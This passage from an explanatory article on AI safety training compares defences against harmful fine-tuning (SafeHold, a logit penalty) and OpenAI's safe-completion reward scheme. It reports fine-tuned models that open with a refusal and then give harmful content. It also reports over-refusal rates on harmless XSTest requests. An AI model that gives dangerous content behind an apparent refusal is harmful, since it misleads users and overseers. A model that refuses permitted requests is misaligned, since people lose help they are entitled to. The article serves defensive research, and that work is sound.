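| Training on complete refusals | 43.3% |
| SafeHold | 23.1% |

Another test shows why the later tokens matter. After harmful fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Coder, Tian and colleagues examined 32 requests for which the model's initial probability of refusing was at least 0.9. The model opened with a refusal but then gave harmful content in 22 of them. These requests had a first-token gap of at least 2.2 in favour of refusal, so measuring only that gap would have been badly misleading.

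The original models answered 52.0% of the malicious requests, more than twice as many as the models trained with SafeHold. The method therefore taught the models to refuse requests they used to answer, as well as preserving earlier behaviour. This is possible because one of its terms trains the models on refusals throughout.

The reported side effects were small. On average, the protected models fully refused 2.7% of harmless XSTest requests and solved 48.4% of ordinary coding problems, compared with 4.3% and 42.0% for the original models. Oddly, models fine-tuned without protection answered nearly all the harmful requests but fully refused 59% of the harmless XSTest ones. It is not obvious why harmful fine-tuning would have that effect, so the over-refusal figures may partly reflect how the judge handled unusual replies.

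SafeHold also depends heavily on its settings. Halving the weight of the refusal term raised the average share of malicious requests answered from 23.1% to 48.5%, and doubling it raised the share to 37.6%. These results come from one training seed, so some of the difference could be chance.

Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, used a simpler penalty. During fine-tuning, it keeps the logits of a few refusal tokens $k$, such as "I" and "cannot", close to their original values at every position $t$:

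$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_k \bigl(z_{t,k}^{\text{original}} - z_{t,k}^{\text{current}}\bigr)^2$$

Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful replies from 0% to 62.3% without the penalty, but the rate stayed at 0% with it. For Llama 3 8B, the same fine-tuning raised the rate from 12.7% to 47.3% without the penalty. With the penalty, the rate was between 4.0% and 13.5%, depending on which tokens the penalty covered.

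The method also helped when the new data was harmless. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on ordinary instructions without the penalty raised the rate of harmful replies to between 23.7% and 31.7%, depending on how many weights the researchers trained. Adding the penalty kept the rate at or below 3.4%. The model still learned the new data almost as well, but each training step took about a third longer.

The penalty doesn't guarantee a wide gap, because other tokens' logits can still rise. Suppose "I" has a logit of 20 and "Sure" has a logit of 10. If fine-tuning raises "Sure" to 22 while "I" stays at 20, the penalty is zero but the gap falls from 10 to −2. The results suggest that this rarely happened, perhaps because holding some logits steady limits changes to the whole model. Bach and Tran found that penalising changes to random tokens also improved safety, which fits this explanation.

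They didn't measure the gap between refusing and complying, or whether the model refused more harmless requests. They also chose a larger $\lambda$ for riskier data, so a company applying the method to customers' data would have to judge how risky each dataset is.

### Rewarding safe help instead of refusal

OpenAI's safe-completion training, which GPT-5 received, calculates the reward for each reply by multiplying its helpfulness score by its safety score, both from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes useful alternatives as well as direct answers, so a refusal that offers alternatives can receive a higher reward than one that doesn't. The next table applies this rule to four replies with invented scores.

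| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Guidance with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Full dangerous answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The product gives no reward for a clearly dangerous answer, but it can give a higher reward to a reply that goes slightly over the safety line if the extra detail makes it much more helpful. Whether training pushes replies across the line therefore depends on how sharply the safety score falls there.

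Yuan and colleagues compared two models trained in the same way, except that one was trained with safe completions and the other with traditional refusals. They used about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users and graded four replies to each. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with unclear intent and about equally safe on plainly harmless and plainly malicious ones, though it did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with illegal activity.

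People also compared the two models on 2,000 requests related to illegal activity:

| Measure | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Replies rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% | 53% |

The share of replies in the most unsafe category fell by a third. OpenAI had revised its safety policy to allow more general information, but the reviewers hadn't seen the policy, which makes their ratings more convincing. The comparison is good evidence that partial help need not make a model less safe overall. But the results are rates and ratings, so they don't show whether either model had wider logit gaps or activation margins.

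The method also aims to make the remaining failures less serious. On 620 requests related to dangerous biology, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the change in safety training may explain only part of the difference.

### Does one boundary still describe such a model?

A model that can refuse, give safe guidance or give an unsafe answer has at least two boundaries. One separates refusing from not refusing, and the other separates safe replies from unsafe ones. Both can be expressed as log-odds:

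$$G_{\text{refuse}} = \ln\frac{P(\text{refuse})}{1 - P(\text{refuse})}, \qquad G_{\text{safe}} = \ln\frac{1 - P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{unsafe})}$$

If every reply is either a refusal or an unsafe answer, the refusal gap and the safety gap are equal. With safe completions, they can differ greatly. Suppose a model refuses a request 50% of the time, gives safe guidance 49.9% of the time and gives an unsafe answer 0.1% of the time. Its refusal gap is 0, which looks as fragile as possible, but its safety gap is 6.9. Suppose a second model refuses 90% of the time and gives an unsafe answer the other 10%. Both of its gaps are 2.2. The second model is further from the refusal boundary but 100 times as likely to give an unsafe answer.

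The first token is also a poor place to measure the safety boundary. Asked the pyrotechnics question that o3 had answered in full, GPT-5 began with "Sorry" and declined to give exact figures, then pointed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft a checklist. Measured by the first-token gap, this reply would count as a refusal, though a judge might reasonably call it a partial answer. The safety of such a reply depends on how much detail it gives, and it can give too much at any point.

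A single refusal boundary still describes the model's behavior reasonably well when the user clearly states an intent to cause harm, because OpenAI's policy then calls for a refusal even if the information would otherwise be allowed. When intent is unclear, testers should measure how often the model gives unsafe detail, since the training is meant to shift the model from refusing to giving safe guidance.
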